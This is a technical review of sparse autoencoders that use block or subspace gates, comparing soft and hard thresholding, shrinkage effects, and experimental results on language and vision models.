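| SASA on Mistral | Batch-level selection in training, block hard-thresholding at inference | Nuclear norm, auxiliary loss |
| Group Lasso BSF, as published | Block soft-thresholding | ℓ1/ℓ2 norm while too many blocks are active, auxiliary loss |
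| Group Lasso BSF, as released | Block hard-thresholding | Number of active blocks |
| Group-ReLU autoencoder | Block soft-thresholding | None |

Only the published Group Lasso BSF and the older group-ReLU autoencoder shrink the blocks they keep. The other gates multiply each block by 0 or 1, so among statistical methods, they most resemble selection based on the number of nonzero blocks. They have little in common with the group lasso beyond using Euclidean length.

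None of these autoencoders uses the proximal operator of the ℓ1/ℓ∞ norm or of the sparse group lasso. Both operators depend on the coordinate axes within a block and can change the block's direction, so neither has the form m(‖u_g‖)u_g.

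## What shrinkage does to a subspace-valued latent

Shrinkage was a known problem in autoencoders with one direction per latent before anyone gated subspaces. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, explain it with a single latent whose true activation is either zero or g. If its decoder column has unit length, training chooses the active code a that minimises

(g − a)²/d + ca

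where d is the dimension of the activation and c is the weight of the ℓ1 penalty. The minimum is at a = g − cd/2, so every active code loses the same amount and a latent weaker than cd/2 disappears. The frequency of the feature cancels out because both terms arise only when it is active. With the settings of their experiments, c = 0.002 and d = 512, the predicted loss is 0.51.

They trained ℓ1 autoencoders on each of the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small language model. In the first five layers, the reconstructions were on average only 84% to 89% as long as the original activations. This ratio overstates the shrinkage because, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, an imperfect reconstruction is shorter than its input even without shrinkage. An unbiased reconstruction that misses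 20% of the squared length, for example, is about 89% as long as the input. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues instead measure the number by which the reconstructions should be divided to minimise the squared error. This number is 1 without shrinkage, but in their ℓ1 autoencoders it was below 1 and fell further as the penalty grew.

To correct shrinkage, Wright and Sharkey train the autoencoder as usual, then freeze the encoder and continue training without the penalty. Learning one scale factor per latent, along with the decoder's offset, reduced the squared error by 6%. Training the whole decoder as well reduced it by 9% and removed 24% of the damage that the reconstructions did to the language model's predictions, measured by perplexity. They had to keep the encoder frozen because training even its offsets without the penalty made the codes much less sparse.

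### Separating detection from magnitude

The Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoids shrinkage during training. Its encoder computes one set of values to decide which latents are active and another to determine their magnitudes, and the ℓ1 penalty applies only to the first set. The yes-or-no decision passes no gradient back, so an auxiliary loss trains the gate by measuring how well its positive values reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. The two parts of the encoder share their directions, which makes the trained network equivalent to a JumpReLU autoencoder.

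Gated SAEs had almost no shrinkage, and they needed about half as many active latents as ℓ1 autoencoders for a similar effect on the language model. To test how much of this improvement came from correcting the magnitudes, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of an ℓ1 autoencoder and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap between the two kinds of autoencoder. The ℓ1 penalty had therefore also led to worse encoder or decoder directions, which rescaling can't fix.

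The decoder may account for little of this. When a slower search algorithm replaced both encoders, the best gated dictionary was only marginally better than the best ungated one, although the gated dictionary came from an autoencoder with about 30 active latents and the ungated one from an autoencoder with about 100.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) extends the remedy to signed codes. Each latent's gate opens when its gate value is above a positive threshold or below a negative one. The thresholds decide whether the latent is active but are not subtracted from its magnitude. With thresholds at 2 and −2 and no other scaling, an input of −3 stays at −3, where soft-thresholding would give −1. The auxiliary loss still uses the soft-thresholded gate values, and without that loss 98% of the latents never became active.

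At 64 active latents, a sign-aware autoencoder explained about as much of the variance as a Gated SAE with twice as many latents. Across six settings, it explained between 0.8 percentage points less and 2.2 more. Its magnitudes were not perfectly calibrated, with median calibration slopes of about 2 to 3, compared with about 1 for AbsTopK. Wieciech and colleagues attribute this to how the gate selects latents rather than to an ℓ1 penalty.

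A signed latent is a block of size one, and its sign is its direction. For a larger block, the equivalent of this gate is block hard-thresholding.

### A ring and a disk

When a block has more than one coordinate, shrinkage can change a feature's shape as well as its size. Suppose a block has two orthonormal decoder columns and its pre-activations form a ring of radius 1 around the origin. Block soft-thresholding at 0.2 shrinks the ring to radius 0.8 without changing any angles, so multiplying the decoder by 1.25 restores the original ring exactly.

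Soft-thresholding each coordinate at 0.2 changes the angles. The point at 20 degrees, (0.94, 0.34), moves to (0.74, 0.14), which is at about 11 degrees. As with the circle in the section on the sparse group lasso, about a quarter of the ring lands on the axes, and no decoder can fully undo this.

Now suppose the pre-activations fill a disk of radius 1 evenly, which can happen if length also carries information. For example, Gupta and colleagues found that prompts that leave the weekday unclear mostly move activations towards the centre of the circle. Block soft-thresholding multiplies a point at radius r by 1 − 0.2/r, which is 0.8 at the edge and 0.5 at radius 0.4, and it sets points at radius 0.2 or less to zero. Multiplying the decoder by 1.25 corrects this shrinkage only at the edge, and a point at radius 0.4 still ends up at 0.25. No linear decoder can correct it across the whole disk,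 because it would have to stretch short codes more than long ones.

The table gives the squared reconstruction error for both shapes as a percentage of the average squared length, first with the original decoder and then with the best linear decoder.

| Operator, threshold 0.2 | Ring, original | Ring, best linear | Disk, original | Disk, best linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block soft-thresholding | 4% | 0% | 7.8% | 1.4% |
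| Soft-thresholding each coordinate | 7.3% | 1.6% | 13.3% | 4.8% |
| Block hard-thresholding | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Reconstruction error understates the damage here. With the best linear decoder, the coordinatewise operator has a reconstruction error of only 1.6%, even though it collapses a quarter of the ring onto four directions.

Block soft-thresholding does less harm than the disk columns suggest if a researcher reads the codes directly. The threshold is known, so the researcher can recover the original vector by adding 0.2 to the length of each non-zero code. This fails only for points within 0.2 of the centre, which make up 4% of the disk and which block hard-thresholding also sets to zero.

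The ring is also a special case because its centre is at the origin. If the same ring is centred at (1.5, 0), its points have lengths between 0.5 and 2.5. Subtracting 0.2 from each length leaves the ring 2 units wide horizontally but only about 1.78 units vertically.

### Why coordinatewise shrinkage favours extra directions

Shrinkage also affects which dictionary training prefers. The section on the sparse group lasso showed this for a plane, where the residual left by the ℓ1 penalty makes a diagonal direction worth adding. Dalili and Mahdavi prove it for any number of dimensions above one. They consider one feature whose points lie evenly on a sphere of radius t in a b-dimensional subspace. The decoder already contains an orthonormal basis v₁, …, v_b of that subspace, each point gets its optimal code, and λ is below t/√b. Some points then have coordinates u_k that all exceed λ in magnitude.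 Soft-thresholding removes λ from each coordinate, which leaves the residual

r = λ Σ sign(u_k) v_k

of length λ√b.

If we add another unit direction inside the subspace, with coordinates c in the basis, its inner product with the residual is λ‖c‖₁ at points whose coordinates have the same signs as c. It becomes active there if this exceeds λ. Every unit vector has an ℓ1 norm above 1 except the basis vectors and their negatives, so any other direction becomes active at some points (their Theorem 2). In a six-dimensional subspace, the inner product can reach 2.45λ.

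They also bound the benefit. At each of those points, the loss falls by at least

½λ²(‖c‖₁ − 1)²

and it rises nowhere, because the new coefficient can stay at zero elsewhere. A related theorem covers dictionaries of fixed width. If the spare columns are copies of basis vectors, turning one copy by an arbitrarily small angle towards the diagonal already lowers the average loss, so training has no reason to stop at the basis.

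The ring shows how strong the incentive is. The table gives the average loss, ½‖y − Az‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with λ = 0.2 and optimal codes.

| Evenly spaced directions in the plane | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 2 (the basis) | 0.216 |
| 4 | 0.188 |
| 8 | 0.182 |
| Limit for ever more directions | 0.180 |

Going from two directions to four brings almost 80% of the possible gain, and going from four to eight brings most of the rest. In a dictionary of limited width, where columns are also needed for other features, the ℓ1 penalty alone would therefore favour a few extra directions per plane much more strongly than dozens. Dalili and Mahdavi's covering theorem predicts very fine splitting because it limits the number of active latents.

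### The same calculation for blocks

Dalili and Mahdavi do not analyse the ℓ1/ℓ2 penalty, so the following calculation is not in their paper. If the feature has one block with orthonormal columns and a weight of 1, then, as noted for the sparse group lasso, its residual has length λ, which is too short for a new single direction to enter. It is also too short for any extra block of weight 1 with orthonormal columns B to enter, because Bᵀ can't lengthen a vector. If the extra block's subspace contains the residual, the two blocks could share the code, but the total loss would be the same.

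On the ring, the single two-column block has a loss of ½ · 0.2² + 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.18 at every point. This is the limit in the table, which the loss under the ℓ1 penalty approaches only as the number of directions goes to infinity.

The result depends on equal weights. The group lasso usually gives a block of size b the weight √b, so the block leaves a residual of length λ√b. A block with a single column has weight 1 and enters as soon as its inner product with that residual exceeds λ in absolute value. The single column therefore enters whenever the activation lies within a certain angle of the column's direction or its opposite. This angle is 45 degrees for a feature block of two dimensions, 60 degrees for four and about 76 degrees for 16.

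Training may not even preserve the large block. For any vector z of b coordinates, ‖z‖₁ ≤ √b‖z‖₂, so splitting the block into b single columns never raises the penalty, and lowers it unless all the coordinates have the same magnitude. On the ring, a two-dimensional block with a threshold of 0.2 has a loss of 0.18. Splitting it into two single columns, each with a threshold of 0.2/√2, reduces the average loss to 0.16 but distorts the angles again.

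Weights that treat noise more evenly in regression can thus put subspaces at a disadvantage when the dictionary is learned. This would affect a dictionary with mixed block sizes, but not the autoencoders of Fel and colleagues, whose blocks are all the same size. A similar preference arises if Top-k ranks blocks by length divided by √b, as Jerpelea and Ananthram tried. A single column that points straight at the activation then outranks a plane that contains the activation.

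### Shrinkage by the gate and by the loss

So far the pre-activations have been fixed, but an autoencoder learns them, so its encoder can make up for the soft gate's shrinkage. For the ring, it can learn pre-activations of length 1.2, which the gate shrinks to codes of length 1. For the disk, it can make all the pre-activations much longer and the decoder columns shorter, so that a threshold of 0.2 hardly matters. However, this also magnifies the noise and interference in inactive blocks, so more of them pass the gate. The effect is the same as lowering the threshold, and as in regression, the threshold has to exceed the noise in the empty blocks.

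The ℓ1/ℓ2 penalty in the loss separately shrinks the codes, even when the gate is hard and leaves active blocks unchanged. Suppose training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₂. For a ring of radius 1 and a decoder with orthonormal columns, the best code length a minimises (1 − a)² + λa, so a = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the encoder learns to produce codes of length 0.8.

Adding a soft gate does not shorten the latent further on the ring, because the encoder lengthens the pre-activations until the gate's output has the length that minimises the loss, which is again 0.8.

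The penalty in the loss distorts the disk less than the soft-thresholding gate does. A linear encoder followed by a hard gate shrinks all codes by the same factor, because it can't subtract a fixed length from each. If we ignore the few points below the threshold, the best factor is 1 − 2λ/3, or 0.73 with λ = 0.4. The disk keeps its shape, so rescaling the decoder restores it.

As with the ℓ1 penalty, training can reduce this penalty by shrinking the codes and enlarging the decoder weights to compensate. A learned soft threshold doesn't prevent this, because halving both the pre-activations and θ_g exactly halves the code. Autoencoders with such a penalty therefore need a limit on the size of the decoder weights. Fel and colleagues state a limit for both the Vanilla BSF and the Grassmannian BSF, but none for the Group Lasso BSF.

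The Vanilla BSF caps the sum of squared decoder entries in each block at 1, which would be a bad match for the ℓ1/ℓ2 penalty. A block that uses b dimensions equally would have perpendicular columns of length 1/√b. To make the same contribution as a block that uses only one direction, it would need a code √b times as long, so its penalty would be √b times as large. This is the same effect as that of the usual group lasso weights, and it favours blocks that use few of their dimensions. Fel and colleagues observe low use of dimensions in the Group Lasso BSF and attribute it to shrinkage, but we can't tell whether this effect contributed because we don't know how they limited its decoder.

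Giving every column unit length doesn't remove the incentive either. When two unit columns are correlated, a code that weights them equally produces a vector longer than the code itself, so the penalty favors columns that point in similar directions. Orthonormal columns, as in the Grassmannian BSF, prevent both effects.

### Shrinkage by SASA's nuclear norm

SASA has neither a soft gate nor a penalty on its codes, but its nuclear-norm penalty shrinks the reconstruction as well. The amount is easy to calculate in the setting of Theorem 3 by Dalili and Mahdavi. A single feature fills a sphere of radius t evenly, one block may be active at a time, and b now stands for the dimension of the feature, which may be smaller than the block. Suppose one block handles every point and its encoder and decoder together multiply the feature by m. The squared error is t²(1 − m)². The combined map A_gW_g has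 b singular values equal to m, so its nuclear norm is bm, and the objective is

t²(1 − m)² + λ_dim bm

Setting the derivative to zero gives

m = 1 − λ_dim b/(2t²)

For the ring, with b = 2, t = 1 and λ_dim = 0.2, the factor is 0.8.

Dalili and Mahdavi's proof agrees with this. They multiply the decoder of the active block by the same factor and show that no other encoder and decoder can do better, provided λ_dim is between 0 and t²/b. Within that range, the factor is above one half. They also prove that every optimal solution sends almost all points to the same block.

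Splitting the feature raises the objective because each block adds its own nuclear norm to the penalty but helps to reconstruct only some of the points. Suppose two blocks split the ring, each reconstructing the points nearest one axis. At λ_dim = 0.2, the objective for this split is lowest when each block keeps only the direction along its axis, and it is then 0.53, compared with 0.36 for a single block. Under the ℓ1 penalty, by contrast, adding directions inside the subspace lowers the loss.

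The formula also explains how the penalty adjusts the number of dimensions. If the feature has variance σ_i² along its i-th principal axis, the best factor for that axis is

m_i = max(1 − λ_dim/(2σ_i²), 0)

so the penalty drops any direction whose variance is at most λ_dim/2. On a sphere all the variances are t²/b, which gives back the single factor above. For an elongated feature, the weaker axes shrink more. With variances of 1 and 0.25 and λ_dim = 0.2, the factors are 0.9 and 0.6, so the second axis falls from half as long as the first to a third as long. A linear decoder can undo this for every axis that the penalty has not removed.

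Unlike the ℓ1/ℓ2 penalty, the nuclear norm can't be lowered by making the codes smaller and the decoder larger, because it depends only on the product of encoder and decoder. But it does depend on how often a feature occurs. SASA averages the squared error over all activations, while each block pays the nuclear norm once. Theorem 3 assumes that the feature is always present. If it is present in only a fraction p of activations and its block is inactive otherwise, the same calculation gives

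m = 1 − λ_dim b/(2pt²)

With b = 2, t = 1 and λ_dim = 0.001, a feature that is always present keeps 99.9% of its length, one present 1% of the time keeps 90%, and one present 0.1% of the time disappears. In Wright and Sharkey's calculation for the ℓ1 penalty, shrinkage did not depend on frequency, but in SASA rare concepts should shrink most, unless they are strong enough to make up for their rarity.

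## What experiments with group gates have found

Most experiments with group gates test whether blocks describe a network's activations better than single directions do. Few compare one gate with another, and those that do usually also change the encoder or the loss.

In an early trial, researchers used an ordinary ReLU instead of a block gate and put the ℓ1/ℓ2 penalty on groups of two latents. Their synthetic data combined 1,600 circles in 200 dimensions, with about 16 circles present in each sample. At first, every group learned two copies of the same direction, which lowers the penalty. An extra penalty on similar columns made the two directions in each group perpendicular, but several groups still shared each circle.

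With a ReLU, this sharing is unavoidable, because two columns with non-negative codes can't cover a whole circle. On layer 7 of GPT-2, latents in the same group tended to fire together, and reconstruction was slightly better than with a standard ReLU autoencoder of equal sparsity. But it still took many latents to represent months and weekdays. Runs with a Top-k gate worked badly, and the cause was not found.

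### Recovering known shapes

Fel and colleagues tested signed codes with block gates on synthetic data with known features. They placed 128 features at random in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments, and the rest were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals. Each sample was a noiseless sum of four features. They matched each feature to the block whose activity best predicted the feature's presence, then measured R², the share of the feature's variance that this block reconstructed on its own.

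All three BSFs scored between 0.93 and 0.97. A TopK autoencoder scored about 0.53, even though each feature could use as many latents as it had dimensions. An ideal decoder given the active subspaces reached 0.99.

The same data suggest that signed codes may help. SMixAE, another autoencoder with multi-dimensional units, scored 0.71 as published. Fel and colleagues removed its rectifier, which allowed signed codes, and made it select blocks separately for each input. The score rose to 0.85, but they made both changes together, so we don't know how much each contributed.

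Chang and Krutsylo rebuilt the test with the released BSF code, using 256 blocks of four dimensions and three seeds. The Vanilla BSF scored 0.968, the Group Lasso BSF 0.933 and the Grassmannian BSF 0.868. The released Group Lasso gate is a hard threshold, so a gate without shrinkage can reach the range Fel and colleagues published. Their published result therefore doesn't show which gate they ran.

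The Grassmannian BSF uses the same Top-k gate as the Vanilla BSF, so the gap between them probably comes from its encoder, which reuses the decoder's directions. Four orthonormal directions in a 128-dimensional space pick up on average 4/128 of the squared length of any unrelated feature. With three other features active, the interference is about 9% of the block's own signal. This would limit R² to about 0.91 even if the gate always chose the right blocks. A free encoder can read each block along directions that overlap less with the other features.

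Jerpelea and Ananthram ran a third version, using a Grassmannian BSF with 256 three-dimensional blocks, and got a mean R² of 0.77. Results for the same design therefore range from 0.77 to at least 0.93 across the three studies. This range is wider than the difference between designs in either study that compared them. Tuning probably explains part of it, since Fel and colleagues report each method at its best setting.

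Jerpelea and Ananthram also clustered the ordinary autoencoder's latents after training, based on how they fired together. This raised its score from 0.36 for single latents to 0.65. When they made some features more likely to occur together, the clustered score fell to 0.59, while the BSF's stayed at 0.77. Clustering therefore gives much of the benefit of blocks without a block gate, but it is less reliable when features are correlated.

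### Features that split between blocks

Block gates reduce fragmentation but do not eliminate it. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten BSFs that differed only in their random seed, and counted how many blocks each feature needed to reach an R² of 0.8. Features needed one, two or more than eight blocks. Every feature fitted into one block in at least one run, so none was too complex for a block. Segments, spheres, helices and tori nearly always fitted into one block, while the other shapes split in some runs.

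Features split across blocks whether the dictionary had 128, 256 or 512 blocks, even when there was exactly one block per feature. Raising the number of active blocks made the splitting worse. When the gate selected eight blocks for four features, no feature fitted into a single block.

We should expect this last result from Top-k, which doesn't penalize a second block as long as no more than k blocks are active. An ℓ1/ℓ2 penalty would increase with the split. For the code (3, 4), it is 5 if both coordinates are in one block, but 3 + 4 = 7 if each has its own. A penalty on the number of active blocks would also increase. Jerpelea and Ananthram studied splitting only with the Grassmannian Top-k design, so it remains unknown whether either penalty prevents it in practice.

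Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 pairs of blocks that ended up sharing a feature. Both blocks started to respond to it at about the third epoch. Their subspaces first became more similar, reaching about twice the overlap of random subspaces, and then moved apart until they were almost perpendicular. Jerpelea and Ananthram suggest that each block learns mainly from the samples on which it fires, which reinforces its differences from the other. They admit that this explanation is incomplete. Two perpendicular parts of a feature reconstruct it best when both blocks fire, yet with four active blocks for four features, the pairs fired together only somewhat more often than chance.

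The proposed remedy is Tournament Top-K, the selection rule described earlier. The block that wins a duel has to reconstruct the feature alone. Which block wins depends on the sample, so both gradually learn the whole feature. Their overlap then grows past 0.5, the limit at which the rule permanently excludes one of them. The duels start only after about 16 epochs, because many pairs that overlap early in training later specialise in different features.

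On data with correlated features, the share of well-recovered shapes rose from 0.77 to 0.90. Jerpelea and Ananthram report this gain only for synthetic data, and they chose the overlap limits after seeing such data. In real networks, related concepts may share directions, which would make the limits harder to set.

Splitting occurs in real networks. BSFs with three-dimensional blocks were trained on two vision models, DINOv3 and CLIP, and individual blocks were then removed to see what changed. Most features were spread over several blocks, and removing blocks had a visible effect only when quite a few were removed at once.

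### Blocks of different sizes

The opposite problem is merging. In the synthetic data, a three-dimensional block sometimes held up to three unrelated line segments. Smaller blocks for simple features should prevent this, so Jerpelea and Ananthram trained a BSF with 128 blocks of one dimension, 38 of two and 90 of three. They tried four selection rules, and all of them failed:

| Selection rule | Result |
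|---|---|
| Top-k on raw length | Three-dimensional blocks won too often, and even segments ended up in them |
| Top-k on length divided by √b | One-dimensional blocks won too often |
| Top-k on length minus λb | Failed in a similar way |
| JumpReLU with a penalty on active units | Also failed |

The second failure matches the preference for single columns noted earlier. Suppose a two-dimensional block contains a circle of radius 1. Dividing the length of the block's vector by √2 gives the block a score of 0.71 at every point on the circle. At least one of two perpendicular single columns scores higher than that everywhere except on the diagonals.

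The gate is probably not the only obstacle. According to the reported measurements, the mixed dictionary would have had a lower loss than the regular one if every feature had ended up in a block of the right size. But features became tied to blocks in the first epochs, and moving a feature to a different block later would have raised the loss for a long time before lowering it.

Features can merge in another way in a crosscoder, an autoencoder with one code for two networks and a separate decoder for each. A single block can represent a feature found only in the first network and another found only in the second, using different coordinates for each. Jerpelea and Ananthram made this much rarer by reserving some blocks for each network.

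### Description length on DINOv3

With real activations, nobody knows the true features, and reconstruction alone can't show which block size is best because larger blocks always reconstruct better. Fel and colleagues therefore counted the bits needed to transmit an activation with a fixed error. The count has four parts:

- the identity of the active blocks
- their coordinates
- the part of the activation that the blocks leave unexplained
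- a share of the dictionary, spread over all activations

Identifying which units are active takes fewer bits with blocks than with single latents. Identifying 16 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 148 bits. If the blocks are three-dimensional, they hold 48 active coordinates, and identifying 48 single latents out of 12,288 would take about 449 bits.

One study trained 288 BSFs on the final layer of DINOv3, with blocks of one to 32 dimensions, and set the permitted error at 20% of the variance. Errors of this size barely affected image classification with a linear classifier, but they did harm depth estimation. For the Grassmannian BSF, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, which were shorter than those from one-dimensional blocks at every dictionary width and sparsity.

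These comparisons hold the number of blocks and the number of active blocks fixed, so identifying the active blocks takes the same 148 bits in the one-dimensional version, and larger blocks save nothing there. Because the one-dimensional version also has fewer coordinates to transmit, larger blocks can do better only by leaving less unexplained.

The result is weaker for the Vanilla BSF, whose best block size was one, two or three, depending on the setting. This may be partly due to how Fel and colleagues count bits. They calculate the number of bits for the coordinates from the size of the codes, which depends on the scale of the decoder. Under the Vanilla BSF's limit on decoder size, a block that uses three dimensions equally needs codes at least √3 times as long as its contribution. This adds about 0.8 bits per active coordinate, or 38 bits for 16 active blocks, but no information. The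 Grassmannian BSF avoids this problem.

The Group Lasso BSF could use the largest blocks before its descriptions grew longer, but it left more of the activation unexplained. Fel and colleagues link this to how many dimensions its blocks use.

### Does shrinkage leave dimensions unused?

To measure this number, Fel and colleagues computed the effective rank of each block's codes, which is b if the codes vary equally in all b directions and 1 if they vary in only one. With 16-dimensional blocks, the Vanilla and Grassmannian BSFs used 60% to 66% of the dimensions, or about ten. The Group Lasso BSF used about 17%, or fewer than three. They attribute the Group Lasso BSF's lower rank to "convex shrinkage", which they say concentrates each block on a few directions.

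If the experiments used the gate in the released code, shrinkage can't have removed dimensions, because that gate doesn't shrink the blocks it keeps and its penalty only counts them. If they used the soft gate described in the paper, the blocks were shrunk, but shrinkage doesn't generally tend to remove dimensions. Block soft-thresholding preserves direction, so a weak coordinate keeps its proportion to a strong one. The ℓ1/ℓ2 penalty also hardly discourages weak coordinates, since adding a perpendicular coordinate of 0.5 to a code of length 5 raises its length to only 5.02.

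However, shrinkage can lower a block's effective rank when weak directions occur on their own. Suppose half of a block's codes lie along one axis with length 3 and half along another with length 1.5, with both signs equally common. The effective rank is 1.65. Soft-thresholding at 1 changes the lengths to 2 and 0.5, and the rank falls to 1.25. Shrinkage could therefore contribute to low effective rank if many blocks contained separate features of unequal strength. Fel and colleagues don't report whether the blocks contained such features.

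Other explanations fit both versions of the gate, including noise in blocks whose feature is absent. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each direction, the pre-activation of an empty block has a typical length of 4σ with 16 dimensions and 1.6σ with 2.7. Top-k keeps the number of active blocks fixed regardless of noise, but with a threshold, more noise activates more empty blocks and raises the penalty. Training can then lower the penalty by leaving dimensions unused. The limit on the decoder's size, noted earlier, may also matter.

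The measured effective rank also depends on the lengths of the decoder columns. Suppose two directions contribute equally to the reconstruction, but one decoder column is four times as long as the other. The code for the longer column then has a sixteenth of the other's variance, and the effective rank is 1.25 rather than 2. Computing the rank from the decoded contributions would avoid this.

A block may use few dimensions because the concept it represents has few. By another measure, which gives less weight to weak directions, Fel and colleagues estimate that DINOv3 concepts have between two and four dimensions on average. The Group Lasso blocks are close to that. Blocks can also use more dimensions than their features have. In a synthetic test by Dalili and Mahdavi, ten-dimensional blocks with a Top-k gate used about seven dimensions for one-dimensional features. Their nuclear-norm penalty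 reduced this to about four, while blocks for eight-dimensional features stayed near eight.

But a feature may need more dimensions than its shape suggests. InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has neurons that detect curves at particular orientations. Fel and colleagues found one Grassmannian block that was active at every orientation. Although orientation is a single angle, 89% of the block's variance was spread over three planes. As the curve makes a full turn, the code goes around once in one plane, twice in another and three times in the third. A block limited to two or three dimensions would lose part of this pattern.

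### SASA on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B

Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with three autoencoders whose latents are single directions: TopK; BatchTopK, which selects the largest latents across a batch of tokens; and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. They trained all four on layer 7 of GPT-2 with 24,576 decoder columns, 300 million tokens of text and 120 active coordinates per token, which for SASA means 20 blocks of six.

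The main measure is absorption. A latent for "starts with E" might not activate on "elephant" because a latent for elephants already encodes the first letter. Anyone who relied on the first latent would miss the word. The mean absorption score measures how much of a concept's representation comes from latents other than its main ones. The scores below are percentages.

| Measure | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SASA |
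|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption, first letters (lower is better) | 21.7 | 25.3 | 37.5 | 11.3 |
| Absorption, concept families (lower is better) | 52.7 | 55.2 | 46.4 | 23.9 |
| Preserved language-model performance | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 98.7 |
| Automated interpretability | 86.3 | 87.7 | 88.4 | 83.2 |

The concept families are sets such as weekdays, colours and countries. For these, a whole SASA block counts as one unit, while each latent of the other autoencoders counts separately. A family that spreads over six directions can therefore fit into one SASA unit but not into one ordinary latent. The first-letter test is the stricter comparison because it treats every coordinate separately for all methods.

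SASA's lead on that test depends on the settings. Across three dictionary widths and three sparsity levels, its mean first-letter absorption was the lowest in four of the nine combinations. With 60 active coordinates, TopK or BatchTopK did better at every width. SASA did better on full absorption, where it had the lowest score in eight of the nine combinations. Full absorption counts the cases where all of a concept's main latents are inactive and another latent is active instead. SASA's advantage on concept families was also more consistent, although it almost disappeared in the largest dictionary with 240 active coordinates, where SASA scored 58.1% and TopK 58.6%.

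Dalili and Mahdavi then tested whether the units that detect a family also show which member is present. A linear classifier given six coordinates identified the member 86.2% of the time with SASA and 68.9% with BatchTopK, the best alternative. With up to 24 coordinates, accuracy rose to 94.8% and 86.7%, respectively.

The selection rule in this test puts the single-direction autoencoders at a disadvantage, because a unit qualifies only if it is active on at least half of the family's examples. If all days of the week are equally common, a latent that responds only to Monday is active on a seventh of the examples and is excluded, even though seven such latents would together identify the day perfectly. The result therefore shows that individual blocks both detect a family and tell its members apart, not that ordinary autoencoders lack the information.

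The third row of the table measures how well GPT-2 predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation, with 100% meaning no loss. SASA loses 1.3 points and the others lose 0.3 or 0.4, so SASA does three to four times as much damage even though the scores are close. The loss grows with block size. In a smaller dictionary with 120 active coordinates, TopK scored 99.5%, and SASA scored 99.0% with blocks of two, 98.8% with blocks of four and 98.5% with blocks of six. With larger blocks, the gate selects fewer separate units for the same number of active coordinates.

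Chang and Krutsylo saw a similar drop in explained variance with larger blocks on photographs, in single runs with 48 active coordinates. Sixteen active three-dimensional blocks explained 64.7% of the variance, and three active 16-dimensional blocks explained 58.9%.

Larger blocks can still reconstruct better when a feature has many dimensions and few coordinates may be active. In another synthetic test, Dalili and Mahdavi combined four features at a time and allowed 32 active coordinates. For 16-dimensional features, TopK spread each feature over 647 latents on average and explained 47% of its variance, while SASA used about two blocks of eight and explained 83%. But for 12-dimensional features, TopK explained 94% and SASA 84%. They had switched off the nuclear norm penalty, so it can't explain SASA's lower score.

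SASA also scored lower on automated interpretability, a test in which a language model describes a unit and then uses the description to predict when the unit will be active. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a block with several related meanings is harder to summarise. One GPT-2 block, for example, responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in a different region of its six-dimensional space.

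None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the gate. SASA also has signed codes and a nuclear-norm penalty, and in the GPT-2 runs it had normalised inputs and learning-rate warmup, which the other autoencoders lacked.

The Mistral-7B comparison is even less controlled. SASA's mean first-letter absorption was 25.9%, compared with 66.1% for a published ReLU autoencoder, and it preserved slightly more of the model's performance (95.1% compared with 94.1%). It used half as many decoder columns and 80 active coordinates instead of 285. But the ReLU autoencoder used an ℓ1 penalty, so some of the improvement may come from removing that penalty rather than from adding blocks.

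SASA's blocks in Mistral influence what the model writes. Dalili and Mahdavi gave the model sentences it would normally complete with a month, and removed the part of the activation that lies in the main month block's subspace. The probability of a month name fell from 86% to 41%. In other sentences, adding a vector from that subspace raised the probability from 6% to 79%, while random vectors of the same length left it near 6%. The remaining 41% suggests that other directions also encode the month. Eight blocks responded to month names, and the two strongest accounted for 67% of their combined activity.

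### Dead blocks

A gate can also leave much of the dictionary unused. *bsf_070926* (asher577, 2026), which describes a BSF for layer 24 of the language model Qwen3-8B, reports 362 live blocks out of 4,096. Each block has 64 dimensions, and 16 blocks are active per token. About eight of these are active on every token and carry roughly half of the code's energy, so only about half of the 16 places are left for blocks that depend on the token. The BSF still explained 86.5% of the variance, which shows that reconstruction can be good even when the gate mostly selects the same blocks.

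Once a block stops being selected, it gets no gradient from the reconstruction error and may never be selected again. The published BSFs have an auxiliary loss to counter this, but asher577 trained on reconstruction error alone. A later version, *bsf_071226*, changes the gate instead. It adds a learned bonus to each block's length before ranking, which makes blocks that rarely fire more likely to be selected and blocks that fire on more than half of the tokens less likely. This version has 2,048 blocks and explained 84.8% of the variance.

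Top-k does not always leave many blocks dead. The crosscoder that Jerpelea and Ananthram trained on DINOv3 and CLIP had only one dead block out of 8,192. The two projects differ in block size, data and training, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

### Soft and hard gates have not met under equal conditions

Chang and Krutsylo come closest to a direct comparison of gates. They trained the three released BSFs on DINOv3 activations from 2,000 photographs, with 1,024 blocks of three dimensions each. For each of 75 kinds of object, they took the difference between the average activation on the object and the average on the rest of the picture. Their Capture score is the share of this difference that a single block reconstructs. A second score measures how well a block's length separates patches that show the object from those that don't. The table gives averages over three seeds.

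| Released design | Capture | Ranking of patches | Variance explained | Active blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 20.9% | 59.4% | 65.2% | 16 |
| Grassmannian | 16.5% | 61.0% | 65.0% | 16 |
| Group Lasso | 21.2% | 55.3% | 64.4% | 18 |

An earlier run with 256 blocks and one seed gave Capture scores of 21.3%, 16.8% and 20.5%. The order of the Vanilla and Group Lasso designs reversed between the two experiments, so neither is clearly better on this measure. The Group Lasso design ranked patches worse in all three seeds and explained slightly less variance despite having more active blocks.

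However, both gates are hard, so the experiment compares a fixed number of blocks with a fixed threshold and does not test shrinkage. The choice of gate also affected Capture much less than the training signal did. When Chang and Krutsylo used object labels to initialise and train a Vanilla BSF with the same gate, Capture rose to 33.0%.

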